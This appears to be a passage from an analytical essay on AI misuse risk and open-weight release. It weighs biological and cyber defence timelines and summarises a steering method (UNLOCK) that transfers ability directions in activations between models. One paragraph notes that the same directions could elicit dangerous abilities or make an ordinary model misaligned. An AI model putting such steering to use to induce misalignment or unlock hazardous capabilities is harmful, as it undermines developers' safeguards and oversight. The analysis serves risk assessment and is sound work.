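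Biology is Dario Amodei's main example of why broad access might not help defenders more than attackers. In the Anthropic post, he worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

The experience in cybersecurity can't settle this, because the two kinds of defence differ in how much of the work a model can speed up. Let $D$ be the time defenders spend on analysis and design, $P$ the time they spend on physical work such as trials and manufacturing, and $s$ the factor by which a model speeds up the analysis. Their response time is

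$$R = \frac{D}{s} + P$$

Suppose a security team needs 20 days to understand a flaw and write a patch, and 10 to install it. A model that makes the understanding and writing ten times faster cuts the total from 30 days to 12. Suppose also that a vaccine needs six months of design and 18 months of trials, production and distribution. Making the design ten times faster cuts the total only from 24 months to 18.6. These invented figures show why a comparable model may work well as a defence against hackers but poorly against pathogens.

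The letter doesn't address this problem. Its sentence about comparable models refers to cybersecurity attackers, and the letter doesn't discuss biology separately. AISI also warns that its cyber results support no inferences about other capabilities.

Amodei's worry also rests on an assumption, not a measurement. He assumes that a model could make the physical work of an attack easy enough, and he wants models tested for this before release. Such tests could measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they wouldn't show how quickly a health service could distribute a vaccine, and whether people are safer depends on both.

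Alexander is less worried because bioterrorists have mostly been ineffective. The median attack on the list of non-state attacks he consulted killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably cause governments to act before a large one became possible.

This depends on somebody attempting a small attack in time, as Alexander acknowledges. If attempts come at random about once every two years, and AI goes from the lower level of danger to the higher one in six months, there is only a 22% chance of an attempt during those six months. Alexander thinks AI would make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would raise that figure. Even so, it seems risky to rely on a small attack coming first when the alternative is a pandemic.

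### When tracing an ability also switches it on

The arguments for early discovery and for tracing behaviour to its sources both apply to research on activations. If an ability corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, a researcher who finds that direction learns something about the mechanism and can also use the direction to bring the ability out.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a strong version of this idea the Master Key Hypothesis. They propose that abilities correspond to directions that researchers can carry over from one model to another. Their method, UNLOCK, starts with two versions of a source model, one that shows the ability and one that doesn't, or shows it only weakly. These can be a base model and its post-trained counterpart, or the same model with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The researchers run both on $n$ questions and average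 the difference between their activations at the last token:

$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h_{\text{with}}(q_i) - h_{\text{without}}(q_i) \right)$$

The target, the model they want to improve, may differ in size from the weaker source model, so its activations may contain a different number of values. To translate the direction $v$ for the target, they run both models on the same questions, pick out the main patterns in each set of activations, and fit a linear map $M$ from the source's patterns to the target's. The translated direction is $v' = Mv$. As the target answers a new question, they scale its activations and $v'$ to length 1, add $\alpha$ times the scaled $v'$ to the scaled activations, and rescale the result to the activations' original length.

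For example, suppose the target's activations are (3, 4), which has length 5, the translated direction is (0, 1), and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Scaling the activations to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), adding half the translated direction gives (0.6, 1.3), and scaling back to length 5 gives about (2.1, 4.5). The signal is as strong as before but points more towards the ability.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of mathematics problems. Nobody changed the target's weights.

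| Source and target | Test | Target alone | Target with UNLOCK | Post-trained version of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B to Qwen1.5-7B | MATH | 8.0 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B | AGIEval Math | 61.1 | 71.3 | 67.8 |

In the first row, only the post-trained model was prompted to reason step by step. In the second, a direction from a small model raised the score of a model more than three times its size above what the larger model's own post-training had achieved.

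The gains were larger when pretraining had already given the target model more of the ability. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK amplifies latent abilities by making the target favour lines of reasoning that are more likely to succeed. This fits Yue and colleagues' account of reinforcement learning. It also means UNLOCK probably can't supply knowledge the target never learned.

The researchers call the method label-free because it finds the direction from questions without needing their answers, but they chose settings such as $\alpha$ by testing which worked best on a separate development set, which presumably did need answers. Both rows involve Qwen models, and results on transfer between families are preliminary. Later Qwen models could recite many problems from MATH, so some of the first gain may be recall. The experiments also covered only ordinary reasoning, and nobody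 knows whether a dangerous ability would transfer as easily.

If a direction from a small model also works in a large base model, a developer could post-train the small model with little compute and use its direction to test the large one before release. Outsiders could do the same after release. The direction that researchers subtracted to repair an emergently misaligned model could also make an ordinary model misaligned. An open-weight developer therefore can't let outsiders look for mechanisms without also letting them use what they find. A research API could separate the two to some extent, because its owner can see which directions people add and block them.

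### Which conditions favour which side

The formula for preparation time helps to show when each side is right. All the figures in this table are hypothetical and in months.

| Situation | $L$ | $d$ | $R$ | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model first, software that updates quickly | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Closed model first, hospital equipment that rarely gets updates | 5 | 1 | 12 | −8 |
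| Published model first, software that updates quickly | 0 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| Closed model first, new vaccine needed | 5 | 1 | 24 | −20 |

Early discovery clearly helps in the first row, because it shortens $d$ and gives defenders time to finish. In the last row, learning of the ability a month sooner makes almost no difference. In that case, it is better to keep the ability out of the weights, for example by filtering the training data, or to withhold the weights until a defence exists.

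The lag also depends on other developers, since withholding a model gains defenders no time once people can download an equally capable one. If no such model is available yet, publishing the first one ends everyone's time to prepare.

Finally, $L$ isn't always zero for a published model, because attackers have to find the ability too. If attackers take six months from the model's release to find it, $L$ is 6 and the defenders in the third row finish two months early. But the defenders lose that advantage if whoever finds the ability immediately publishes the method. Security researchers who find a software flaw face the same problem, and they usually tell the people who can fix it before telling everyone else. With an open model, that may mean announcing that an ability exists while keeping the method private until defenders are ready.
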